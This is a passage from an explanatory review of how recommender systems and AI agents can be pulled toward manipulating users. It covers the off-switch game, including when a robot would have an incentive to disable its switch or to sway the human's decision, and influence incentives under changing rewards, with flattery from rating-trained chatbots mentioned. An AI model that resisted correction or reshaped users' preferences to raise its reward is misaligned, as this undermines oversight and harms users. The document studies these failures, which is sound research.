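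A session therefore has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the person consumes $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. Once that interest has gone, she stays for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average and loses $W$ on each. Her expected value $S$ and the expected length of the session $T$ are

$$S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self foresees all this, so if $S$ would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

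Take two services, both with $v=3$ and $W=1$:

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Span $q$ | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness $p$ | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Items the reflective self wanted | 4 | 2 |
| Items consumed, $T$ | 5 | 5 |
| Value to the user, $S$ | 7 | 1 |

The two services have the same average session length, but their value to the user differs by a factor of seven. The full distribution of session lengths would not distinguish them either, because swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged.

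### When more engagement means less value

Suppose the second service makes its content steadily more moreish, starting from not moreish at all and changing nothing else. At $p=0$, people consume two items and gain 4. At $p=0.5$, they consume three and gain 3. At $p=0.8$, they consume six and gain nothing, and beyond that they quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement always gives the user exactly zero value. An engineer who ran an A/B test at each step would see engagement rise every time until users suddenly quit.

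Moreish content can still be good for people. If more gripping videos are also more enjoyable, so that $v=3+2p$, the user's value rises from 4 at $p=0$ to 5 at $p=0.5$. It then falls to zero at $p\approx0.88$, where sessions average about 9.5 items. Up to $p=0.5$, the designers would have done well to follow an engagement metric.

The general theorem covers any range of content a platform might choose from. If the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than the best available, then either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur even when the user has no impulsive self. A single good tutorial with $v=5$ and $q=0$ takes one item and leaves her with 4, while a drawn-out series with $v=2$ and $q=2/3$ takes three items on average and leaves her with 3. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value,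 maximising engagement comes close to maximising what the user gets.

The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, but it fails because it misinterprets their behaviour. A non-profit service or a browser plug-in that re-ranked a feed using the same data would fail in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about unwanted time. Such a survey could distinguish the first service in the table, whose users meant to consume four items and consumed five, from the second, whose users meant to consume two. But surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks, and reducing regret is a poor objective by itself because people who never open the app have no regrets about it.

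The model treats the reflective self's judgement as what the person really wants, a philosophical choice that someone who enjoyed an unplanned evening of videos might reject. It does not estimate $p$ or $q$ for any actual service, and it leaves out the part of addiction in which past use changes later enjoyment. Preferences stay fixed in the model, so a system can serve people badly without changing what they want.

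### Users who do not yet know what they like

Surveys work only if people know their own tastes. In the two-selves model, the reflective self at least knows what an average item is worth to her. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) instead models a consumer who has to learn her tastes. Her true preferences are fixed, but she has only estimates of them, which she revises after each experience. A provider decides what she experiences, often in bundles, such as a playlist that mixes genres.

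She revises her estimates when an experience turns out better or worse than she predicted. Write $\beta_i$ for the true value of good $i$, $\hat\beta_i$ for her estimate and $x_i$ for the amount of it in the bundle. The average surprise is

$$\sum_i x_i(\beta_i-\hat\beta_i)$$

Suppose jazz and pop are both worth 1 to a listener, but she thinks jazz is worth 0.8 and pop 1.2. She expects a playlist that is half jazz and half pop to give her 1, and on average it does. Her two errors cancel, so she has no reason to revise either estimate, however often she hears such a playlist. An hour of jazz alone gives her 1 when she expected 0.8, so she starts to correct her estimate.

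How uncertain she is about her preferences depends on the variety of her past experience as well as the amount. If the rows of a matrix $X$ record the bundles she has had, the uncertainty of her estimates is $\sigma^2(X'X)^{-1}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the random variation in how much she enjoys any one experience. Suppose she has heard jazz and pop together ten times and each alone once. Hearing them together again would not reduce her uncertainty about which she likes better, but hearing jazz alone once more would reduce the variance of that comparison by about a third.

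Della Lena and colleagues show that this holds in general. A provider who knows nothing about a consumer's errors can slow her learning most by repeating the combination of goods that dominates her history, which is roughly what a recommender does when it favours popular items. The provider can speed up her learning by offering whatever differs most from the patterns she has already experienced. She learns all her preferences in the long run only if new experiences keep adding information about every good and every contrast between goods, so if a genre drops out of the feed, she never learns what it was worth to her.

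This is a mathematical result, and the paper's remarks about firms such as Netflix illustrate it but don't test it. But it makes the two-topic learner's problem worse. When a greedy system stops showing topic B, the user, like the system, may stop learning about B. She may then sincerely say in a survey that she doesn't want more of it.

### Users who train their feeds

People also consider how the algorithm will respond to their choices. Suppose a listener would enjoy a song she is slightly ashamed of. Playing it is worth 1 to her now, but she expects the recommender to play three similar songs later, each of which would annoy her by 0.5. She skips the song because the total, $1-1.5=-0.5$, is negative. A recommender that treats the skip as a judgement of the song will infer that she dislikes it.

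Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for such behaviour with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the study was about learning people's music preferences. After a warm-up, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns. The researchers controlled the songs, so differences in behaviour could come only from what people believed. Participants who read that the algorithm relies mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it relies mainly on listening time.

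Some participants might have just done what the instructions seemed to ask for, but Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot be the main explanation, partly because people who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants described strategies they use on real platforms, such as browsing in incognito mode, keeping separate accounts for different moods and ignoring things they like to avoid getting too many of them. The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change what people do, but we don't know how much this distorts the logs of a large service, where few people read a description of the algorithm.

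Users also sometimes try to change what other people are shown. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users, and 32 said they had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. The paper models a recommender that explores too little to learn a minority's tastes and therefore shows them what the majority likes. In this model, the minority's recommendations improve if enough majority users deliberately engage with niche items.

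Fedorova and colleagues also simulated this with data on young-adult books from Goodreads, a site where readers record what they read. They altered the records of 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books, so that these readers appeared to support ten niche titles and their authors. A recommender trained on the altered records gave the targeted niche readers much better recommendations and was almost as accurate overall. If a platform aims for engagement, such a protest also raises its score, because the protest consists of extra clicks.

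Strategic behaviour is different from inconsistent preferences. The listener who skips the song knows what she wants and is acting on it sensibly. She is trying to teach the system, but the system records her skip as an ordinary reaction to the song. A well-known proposal from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, starts from a machine designed on the assumption that people will try to teach it.

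### A machine that stays unsure of its objective

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter $\theta$, which represents the human's preferences and is known only to the human. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible values of $\theta$ and updates it by observing what the human does. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human makes her preferences clear and the robot learns them.

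In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items by hand, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 1.00, or 0.04 less, but the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, or 3.2 more.

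So a person's best behaviour can change when they are being watched, and a system that assumes it doesn't will learn less than it could. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later introduced a much faster way to solve the same game, which also removed the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching.

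Two assumptions of the original game matter for recommenders. The game assumes that the human knows her preferences, whereas the consumer studied by Della Lena and colleagues does not. It also assumes that $\theta$ never changes, so it cannot represent a robot that alters what the human wants.

### The off-switch game

If a machine is unsure what a person wants, it may do better to let her decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show when this is so. A robot is considering an action worth an unknown amount $U$ to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it. If $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, the robot's gain from waiting is

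$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],0\}$$

Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields $0.6\times10-0.4\times10=2$ on average. If the robot waits, a human who judges correctly allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields $0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6$ on average, 4 more than acting at once. The robot defers because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks, so it doesn't need an instinct to obey.

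*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot cannot always trust the human to be rational. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields $6-10e$:

| Chance that the human errs | Value of deferring | Advantage over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 10% | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 |
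| 50% | 1 | −1 |

With equal stakes like these, the robot should defer only if the human is wrong less often than its own best guess, which here is wrong 40% of the time. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good should stop deferring once the human is wrong more than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show its passenger a big red off switch. By the same arithmetic, a robot whose confidence is misplaced will also stop deferring, and they warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct. However, an agent that is unsure of everything is of little use.

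*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a later version by other researchers, finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The table shows why uncertainty isn't enough: the robot is just as uncertain in the last row as in the first.

The human's errors may not be random, because the robot can influence them. Suppose she always allows good actions, but the way the robot presents its actions leads her to allow a bad one with probability $s$. Waiting then yields $6-4s$. The advantage of deferring halves to 2 at $s=0.5$ and disappears at $s=1$, when she allows everything. At that point the robot still asks for permission each time, but it learns nothing from her answer. If it scored itself by how often she said yes, it would get its highest score here, so its objective could reward it for changing the user.

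An impulsive self has a similar effect. Suppose a hook triggers the impulsive self three times in four, and the impulsive self always allows the action. If the reflective self decides correctly the rest of the time, waiting yields $0.75\times2+0.25\times6=3$, only 1 more than not asking.

### Are deployed recommenders like this?

Exploration resembles the assistance proposal in that the system acts to reduce its own uncertainty, but that uncertainty is about how often the user will click. The reward formula fixes the value of a click at one point, and no response from the user can lower it. The robot in the off-switch game is instead uncertain whether the outcome is good for the human, and it treats her decision as evidence about that.

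If a user closes the app, the off-switch game would treat this as a reason to think that the feed was not serving her and that the system's objective might be wrong. A recommender with a long horizon also learns from her leaving, but only through the reward lost when the session is shorter. Training then moves it towards items after which people stay, without questioning the objective.

Buttons such as "dislike" come closer to an off switch than clicks or viewing time do. In OneRec-V2, a dislike overrides the other signals in a video's score, but in Kuaishou's notification system other activity can outweigh it, so the system may act against the user's objection. Some services give people more direct control over their feed. *PILOT* (2025), a paper on tools for writing one's own feed, cites an experiment by Harper and colleagues in which users received explicit controls and adjusted the same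 recommender in very different ways. Such controls let users state preferences that their behaviour alone leaves unclear, provided that the system gives their settings priority over its own predictions.

A recommender could not easily ask permission for every video, and in a sense a page of thumbnails already leaves the choice to the user. But she can choose only from what is on the page, and she often has to watch a video to find out whether it was worth watching. The system also has other evidence about her preferences, such as the logs of millions of similar people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation of their model. When the human's decision is not the only evidence about her preferences, a robot may have an incentive to disable its off switch, gather the other evidence and then decide for itself.

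### A reward for hidden satisfaction

*MTRec* (2025), by a team from Huawei and three universities, describes a system that tries to learn how users feel about items, which their clicks may not show. For example, a reader may click on a news article because of the headline and feel uncomfortable after reading it. The team calls a user's private feeling about an item a "mental reward" and uses inverse RL to infer it from behaviour. The system learns a distribution of possible rewards for each situation, since the same item may please someone one day and not the next. A second term in the training objective then pushes the recommender towards items with a high inferred reward.

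To make the inference possible, the team assumes that users act to maximise their accumulated mental reward, an assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues drop. If people often keep watching against their better judgement, inverse RL will count the extra viewing as satisfaction.

The team says it is almost impossible to evaluate the inferred rewards directly, because nobody has recorded the true ones, so it offers indirect support. On Amazon book data, the average inferred reward falls over the first ten steps, as one would expect if people get tired. A noticeable share of the actions users took also have low inferred rewards. The team interprets this as a mismatch between what people do and what they want, but errors in the estimates would produce the same pattern.

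In a test on a simulated shopping site, the team learned the mental reward from 100,000 "high-quality" sessions, meaning those in which users clicked on more than half of what they saw. Adding this reward raised the click rate of one RL recommender from 0.54 to 0.68 and of another from 0.71 to 0.91. Because the team had defined good sessions by their clicks, the gain in clicks is weak evidence of greater satisfaction.

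The live test ran for seven days on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. Average viewing time rose by about 7% compared with a model trained on clicks, and the team concludes that *MTRec* improves the quality of recommendations. That may be right, since viewing time is at least a different measure from the clicks that the older model learned from. But users can watch for longer and get less value, as the second service in the table above shows. Its sessions average five items and are worth 1 to the user. A 7% increase in session length would raise that value to 1.7 if the content held the user's real interest for longer, but lower it to 0.65 if the content became more moreish.

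## Theory: when a learning system gains from changing its users

Most models of hidden preferences keep a person's tastes fixed while a system tries to infer them. If tastes can change, a recommender can perform well by manipulating its users into more predictable preferences instead of catering to the tastes they already have, according to an influential argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The argument comes from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), as summarised in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022).

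A recommender system can gain clicks by making a user more predictable, even if she ends up liking nothing more than before. Suppose a reader wants football on half of her visits and politics on the other half, and her history doesn't show which she will want today. Whatever the system recommends, she clicks half the time. If a long run of political stories leaves her wanting politics on nine visits out of ten, the system can recommend politics every time and get 0.9 clicks per visit. The extra 0.4 clicks come from her being easier to predict, not from her enjoying her reading more.

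### A decision process in which the person can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem an exact form. Russell is one of the paper's authors. They start from the Markov decision process, in which a single reward function scores every outcome, and add a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state $\theta$ covers whatever affects how a person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule becomes

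$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The transition function gives the probability of each possible next situation $s_{t+1}$ and next cognitive state $\theta_{t+1}$, so an action can change the person's cognitive state as well as the situation. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process.

Each reward function also covers situations in which the person would be in a different state. For example, someone can say in the morning how she wants an app to treat her late at night, when she will want something else. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have.

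Their main example is a system that can show a user conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, he scores the conspiracy material at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100. Doing nothing scores 10 in his natural state, to judge by a second example that the paper describes as mathematically identical. If the system adds up the scores he gives at each step, the totals are:

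| Steps counted | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

The policy that influences the user takes the lead at the third step, and after ten steps it is ahead by 800 to 100. If doing nothing scored 0, the two policies would tie at two steps, and the influencing policy would still lead from the third.

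A discount factor works like a limit on the number of steps. If the system serves this user indefinitely, influencing the user increases its total discounted reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55. In the two-topic example the threshold was about 0.992, because the change took fifty recommendations and then gained only a tenth of a click each time. Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers for the conspiracy example, so 0.55 can't be applied to a real service, but the comparison shows that quick changes with large gains can benefit even a system that looks only a little way ahead.

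### Why engagement rewards the change

The table scores each step by the user's cognitive state at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

where $H$ is the horizon. They argue that RL recommenders implicitly maximise it. A recommender earns its reward from today's clicks today and from next month's clicks next month. If the user has changed in between, the later clicks come from the changed person, and the formula counts them in full. The person he was at the start has no say over them.

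This correspondence assumes, as a simplification, that a click expresses how the user evaluates an item at that moment. But people also click on things they regret, as in the two-selves model. Carroll and colleagues accept this and let $\theta$ include biases and passing moods, on the grounds that existing methods for learning rewards pick these up along with preferences.

They also prove a general result for a deterministic setting in which a person has two cognitive states and one action switches them permanently from the first to the second. If the best average reward per step is higher after the switch than without it, every optimal policy makes the switch once the horizon is long enough, however much reward is lost in switching. In the two-topic example, without discounting, the later gain makes up for the early loss after another hundred recommendations.

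Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In another example from the paper, a person in his first state gives doing nothing 5 points and influence 0, while in his second state he gives them 25 and 20. In both states he prefers doing nothing by 5 points. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns $0+20+25=45$, because he gives everything 20 more points in the second state. A feed that made people more willing to click on anything would gain reward in the same way.

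A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, turning the user into a conspiracy theorist is best for him overall. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes one can add up scores over time and compare them between a person's earlier and later selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. A defender could instead say that the user's natural self should score the change far below −100, and lower still for a longer horizon. But his conspiracy-theorist self could then raise its own scores, and each self would keep changing its scores to outweigh the other's.

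### Scoring by a person's first preferences

An obvious remedy is to record what the user wants at the start and score everything by that:

$$U_{\text{IR}}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Under this objective, which Carroll and colleagues call initial reward, the conspiracy material scores −100 every time for a user who starts in his natural state, so the system does nothing, however long the horizon is.

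If the system instead starts with a user who is already a conspiracy theorist, it scores every step by the conspiracy theorist's wishes and keeps showing him conspiracy material. If he returns to his natural state, the highest-scoring policy is to make him a conspiracy theorist again, over his current objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Updating the record of his wishes from time to time may not help, because a user whom the system has kept in one state will ask to stay there at each update.

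Kasirzadeh and Evans give a more ordinary example. Suppose a service freezes its estimate of a user's preferences and rewards its recommender for the engagement this estimate predicts. If she later develops an interest in politics without the system's help, the recommender will continue to show her political content only rarely, even though she clicks on it whenever it appears.

A system that maximises a person's initial preferences can also gain from changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man, also called Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. An assistant that maximises reward as judged by his initial preferences encourages him until he becomes a poet. He then hates the life and scores it at −10 per step, but the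 assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation should count. The table shows what the best policy does under each objective for Derek and for the conspiracy user, who starts in his natural state with at least three steps to go.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Conspiracy user | Derek |
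|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influence | Nothing |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing | Influence |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as he would have become without the system | Nothing | Influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must leave the course of his preferences unchanged | Nothing | Nothing |
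| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Nothing | Influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All versions of the person | Nothing | Nothing |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it counts only their final preferences. The system gains from showing the conspiracy material even at a horizon of one step, because the person has become a conspiracy theorist by the time they evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which may reward flattery for the same reason.

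ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, allows a policy $\pi$ only if every version of the person would do at least as well under it as under a policy that does nothing:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta\in\Theta$$

Among the policies that pass, it picks one where switching to any other would make things worse for at least one version of the person or better for none. This permits influence that every version would welcome. But a single dissenting version can block a policy, and in the conspiracy example the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

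Each of the eight either permits influence that seems wrong in some example or is so cautious that the system becomes useless. The examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues offer them only as proof that such failures exist, not as evidence of how often they would occur in a real service. But the examples do show that the difficulty would remain even for a company that knew its users' preferences perfectly and cared only about their welfare.

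### A causal diagram with hidden opinions

In the dynamic-reward process, the user's changing evaluations are part of the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead treat the user as part of the environment. In their model, the reward is a fixed formula that turns clicks or likes into points. A change in the user can alter how often the system gets a click, but not the formula. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on clicks expressing what people want.

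They represent the problem as a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for decisions, for facts about the world and for rewards, joined by arrows from causes to effects. The hidden variable from their example of Alice and Bob appears in it as $\theta$. Two of its paths matter here:

$$A_x\to S_{x+1}\to R_x$$

$$A_x\to\theta_{x+1}\to S_{x+2}\to R_{x+1}$$

On the first path, the system recommends an article ($A_x$), the user's response enters the record ($S_{x+1}$), and the system receives its reward ($R_x$). The designers intended this path. On the second path, the recommendation changes the user's opinions ($\theta_{x+1}$), which affect her response to the next recommendation and therefore a later reward.

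The researchers say a variable has an instrumental control incentive if it lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The path shows only that influencing the variable could affect the reward. The system has an "instrumental goal" to influence the variable in a particular direction if doing so would also increase the expected reward. In the example of the reader with two interests, moving her towards politics meets both conditions.

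Kasirzadeh and Evans then call user tampering "learnable" if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden opinions. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one possible state, its trained policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. They stress that a particular system may not learn tampering even when it is learnable.

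The second definition gives researchers a clear test, but they can run it only where they can build both worlds, which in practice means in a simulation. Taken literally, the definition also covers some systems that only adapt to their users' tastes. If people come to like whatever they see often, a myopic system will learn that a long history of cooking videos predicts clicks on cooking. It would learn a weaker connection in a world where tastes don't change, so the two policies could differ even though the system gains nothing from changing its users in either world.

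Safety researchers had already proposed several solutions to reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these do not apply to recommender systems. They work only if the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes next, but a user's hidden opinions affect her clicks, which the system observes. If engineers removed all trace of her responses from the record, the system could no longer learn which recommendations worked. The solution that might still apply is to freeze a model of her preferences, but this brings back the problem of the user with a new interest in politics.

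### Does a shorter horizon help?

Since the conspiracy strategy increases reward only from the third step, an engineer could block it by having the system count rewards from only the first two steps. Researchers have disagreed about how well a short horizon prevents influence in general. As Carroll and colleagues recount, some have advised keeping systems myopic, others have given examples in which a one-step horizon still rewards influence, and work at YouTube suggested that a longer horizon can remove some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

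A short horizon favours myopic behaviour for two reasons. First, it limits how much a system can change its users. If changing someone's taste takes fifty recommendations, a system trained on runs of ten cannot complete the change during training. Second, influencing users often reduces clicks at first, and a short horizon may end before later clicks make up for the loss.

The third effect works against a short horizon, which can hide the harm that influence does later. A misleading headline earns a click now but makes the reader trust the service less. A myopic system counts only the click, so clickbait is its best choice. A system with a longer horizon also counts the clicks it later loses from disillusioned readers, so it does better by showing ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

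Some influence earns more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step as its effect wears off. Over five steps, influence earns 4 in total and doing nothing earns 5. Influence earns more over six steps (10 versus 6) and continues to do so up to fifteen (19 versus 15), but from sixteen steps onward doing nothing earns more again. Lengthening the horizon from three steps to ten would therefore create an incentive to influence users, and lengthening it from ten to thirty would remove that incentive.

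A real service can influence its users in many ways, and each raises the system's reward over its own range of planning horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose engineers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but the system can then gain by encouraging addiction. Shortening the horizon again would bring the clickbait back. OneRec-V2's reward covers a single video, so it gives the system no incentive to change users in ways whose effects appear only next week. The system could still gain from videos that hold people's attention in ways they later regret.

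It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a company trains every version of its recommender to predict the next click but keeps whichever version has the best seven-day retention. This selection favours any version that happens to have changed its users so that they come back more often, even though no version is trained to optimise anything beyond the next click.

### Removing the incentive without removing the effect

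Farquhar and colleagues change which consequences of an action count towards the reward, without changing the horizon. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what one wants for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. A user's preferences are an example, since few people would want to specify which preferences everyone else should have.

The system then trains on a path-specific objective, which leaves out any reward that reaches it through the delicate part. Write $Z$ for the user's preferences and $\bar a$ for some default action. Instead of the reward that action $a$ would really bring, the system maximises

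$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\big]$$

This is the total reward the system would receive if it took action $a$ while the user's preferences developed as they would have under the default. In the conspiracy example, let the default be that the user stays in his natural state. Showing him the material three times now scores −300, and doing nothing scores 30. He would enjoy the second and third showings, but that enjoyment doesn't count toward the score.

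The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

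A recommender built like this would respond to new interests that users developed on their own, which would avoid the lock-in that comes with permanently frozen preferences. But it would also respond to changes it had caused by accident. If its recommendations strengthened a user's taste for cooking videos, its next decision would start from the stronger taste. It would show more cooking videos, and the taste could grow again, even though the system would never gain from making it grow.

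Farquhar and colleagues found such a drift when they tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw, and that those who clicked on their recommendations used the service more. The researchers trained a population of recommenders and periodically replaced the worst with copies of the best. They then applied the path-specific objective to the score they used to choose which recommenders to copy. All three versions of the method slowed the change in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and they increased training time by less than 15%.

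The preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows people the same topics, which was enough to change their preferences in this simulation. The researchers conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare stability to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays closed under random fumbling.

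Carroll and colleagues suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since people already hold on to them despite many others' attempts to change them. They also describe how this stability could fail if the content a user finds most interesting, given her present views, would also radicalise her. A recommender that gives her what interests her most would then radicalise her without any incentive to do so. Because of cases like this, they use a broader definition, under which an objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy changes the course of the user's preferences, even as a side effect.

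In practice, the designers also need a correct causal diagram of the user and some way to observe her preferences. Experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific effect over more than one step, so the designers must rely on a simulator or on further assumptions. They must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Their simulation protected users' preferences but let the recommender build loyalty, on the grounds that good service may fairly win it. Someone worried about compulsive use might want to protect users from that as well.

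### What an incentive leaves open

The theorem about long horizons compares optimal policies, which training may never come close to finding. To discover the conspiracy strategy from logs, a learner would need runs in which an earlier policy kept showing the material to people who disliked it at first. A production recommender rarely repeats an item type that has just scored badly, so its logs may contain few such runs. Carroll and colleagues say it is still unknown whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Kasirzadeh and Evans did train a learner that found one, but they used simulated users whose opinions were designed to be changeable.

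The theory also assumes that recommendations can change people's interests enough to matter. In the example of the reader, the system gains because political stories raise her interest in politics from half of her visits to nine in ten. If they could raise it only to 52%, the system would gain at most two clicks in every hundred visits, and any early loss could easily outweigh that. If they had no lasting effect on her, the incentive would disappear. We can't determine from the objective alone how much recommendations change actual readers.

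Influence can be beneficial. People use educational software and therapy chatbots because they want to change, and Carroll and colleagues say that in such cases beneficial influence may be the main reason to build the system. Their second example, a personal trainer app, has the same mathematics as the conspiracy case. When Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, she scores a nudge to exercise at −100. Once she is energised, she scores nudges at +100, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would say that the app should nudge Diana and that the recommender should leave the conspiracy user alone, but any objective based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

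The designers of a fitness app can choose to side with the energised Diana, although she might object that her wish to be left in peace deserves respect too. The choice is harder for a general video feed, which covers hobbies, holidays and political parties, because the right answer may differ for each. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another acceptably without an agreed theory of which preferences count when a person changes.

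Measuring influence also requires a baseline, and researchers have not agreed on a neutral one. Natural-shifts reward and ParetoUD, for example, both compare what happens to the user with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The conspiracy example includes an action that does nothing, but a feed has to show something, and even a random selection influences the user. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default because a service that ranks by readers' votes would probably show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, readers' disillusionment would be part of the baseline, and under the paper's definition a recommender that showed them ordinary news would count as influencing them.

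## Simulations: recommenders trained on artificial users

Researchers can test whether a recommender learns to influence users by training it on artificial users whose tastes respond to recommendations. They can read every user's true preferences at each step, which click logs don't record, and run the same users again with a different recommender. But they also have to decide how recommendations change the users. A simulation can show that a recommender exploits a weakness in its users, but the researchers put that weakness there.

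### Myopic learners that stop being myopic

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that are supposed to ignore the later effects of their choices. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score through such a shift, by changing either what people like or which people use the service. For example, a recommender that predicts correctly 80% of the time for half its visitors and 40% of the time for the other half is 60% accurate overall. If the second half leave, its accuracy rises to 80%, although nobody's tastes have changed.

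Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it did not exist. Myopic training is one way of hiding an incentive, and they asked whether a change in the training method could bring it out again. Their simplest test with rewards is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
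| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a whole point at the next step. A recommender faces the same choice when showing an item would lose half a click today but gain a full click tomorrow by changing the user. A learner with a discount factor of zero should always defect, and the researchers want that behaviour in this test.

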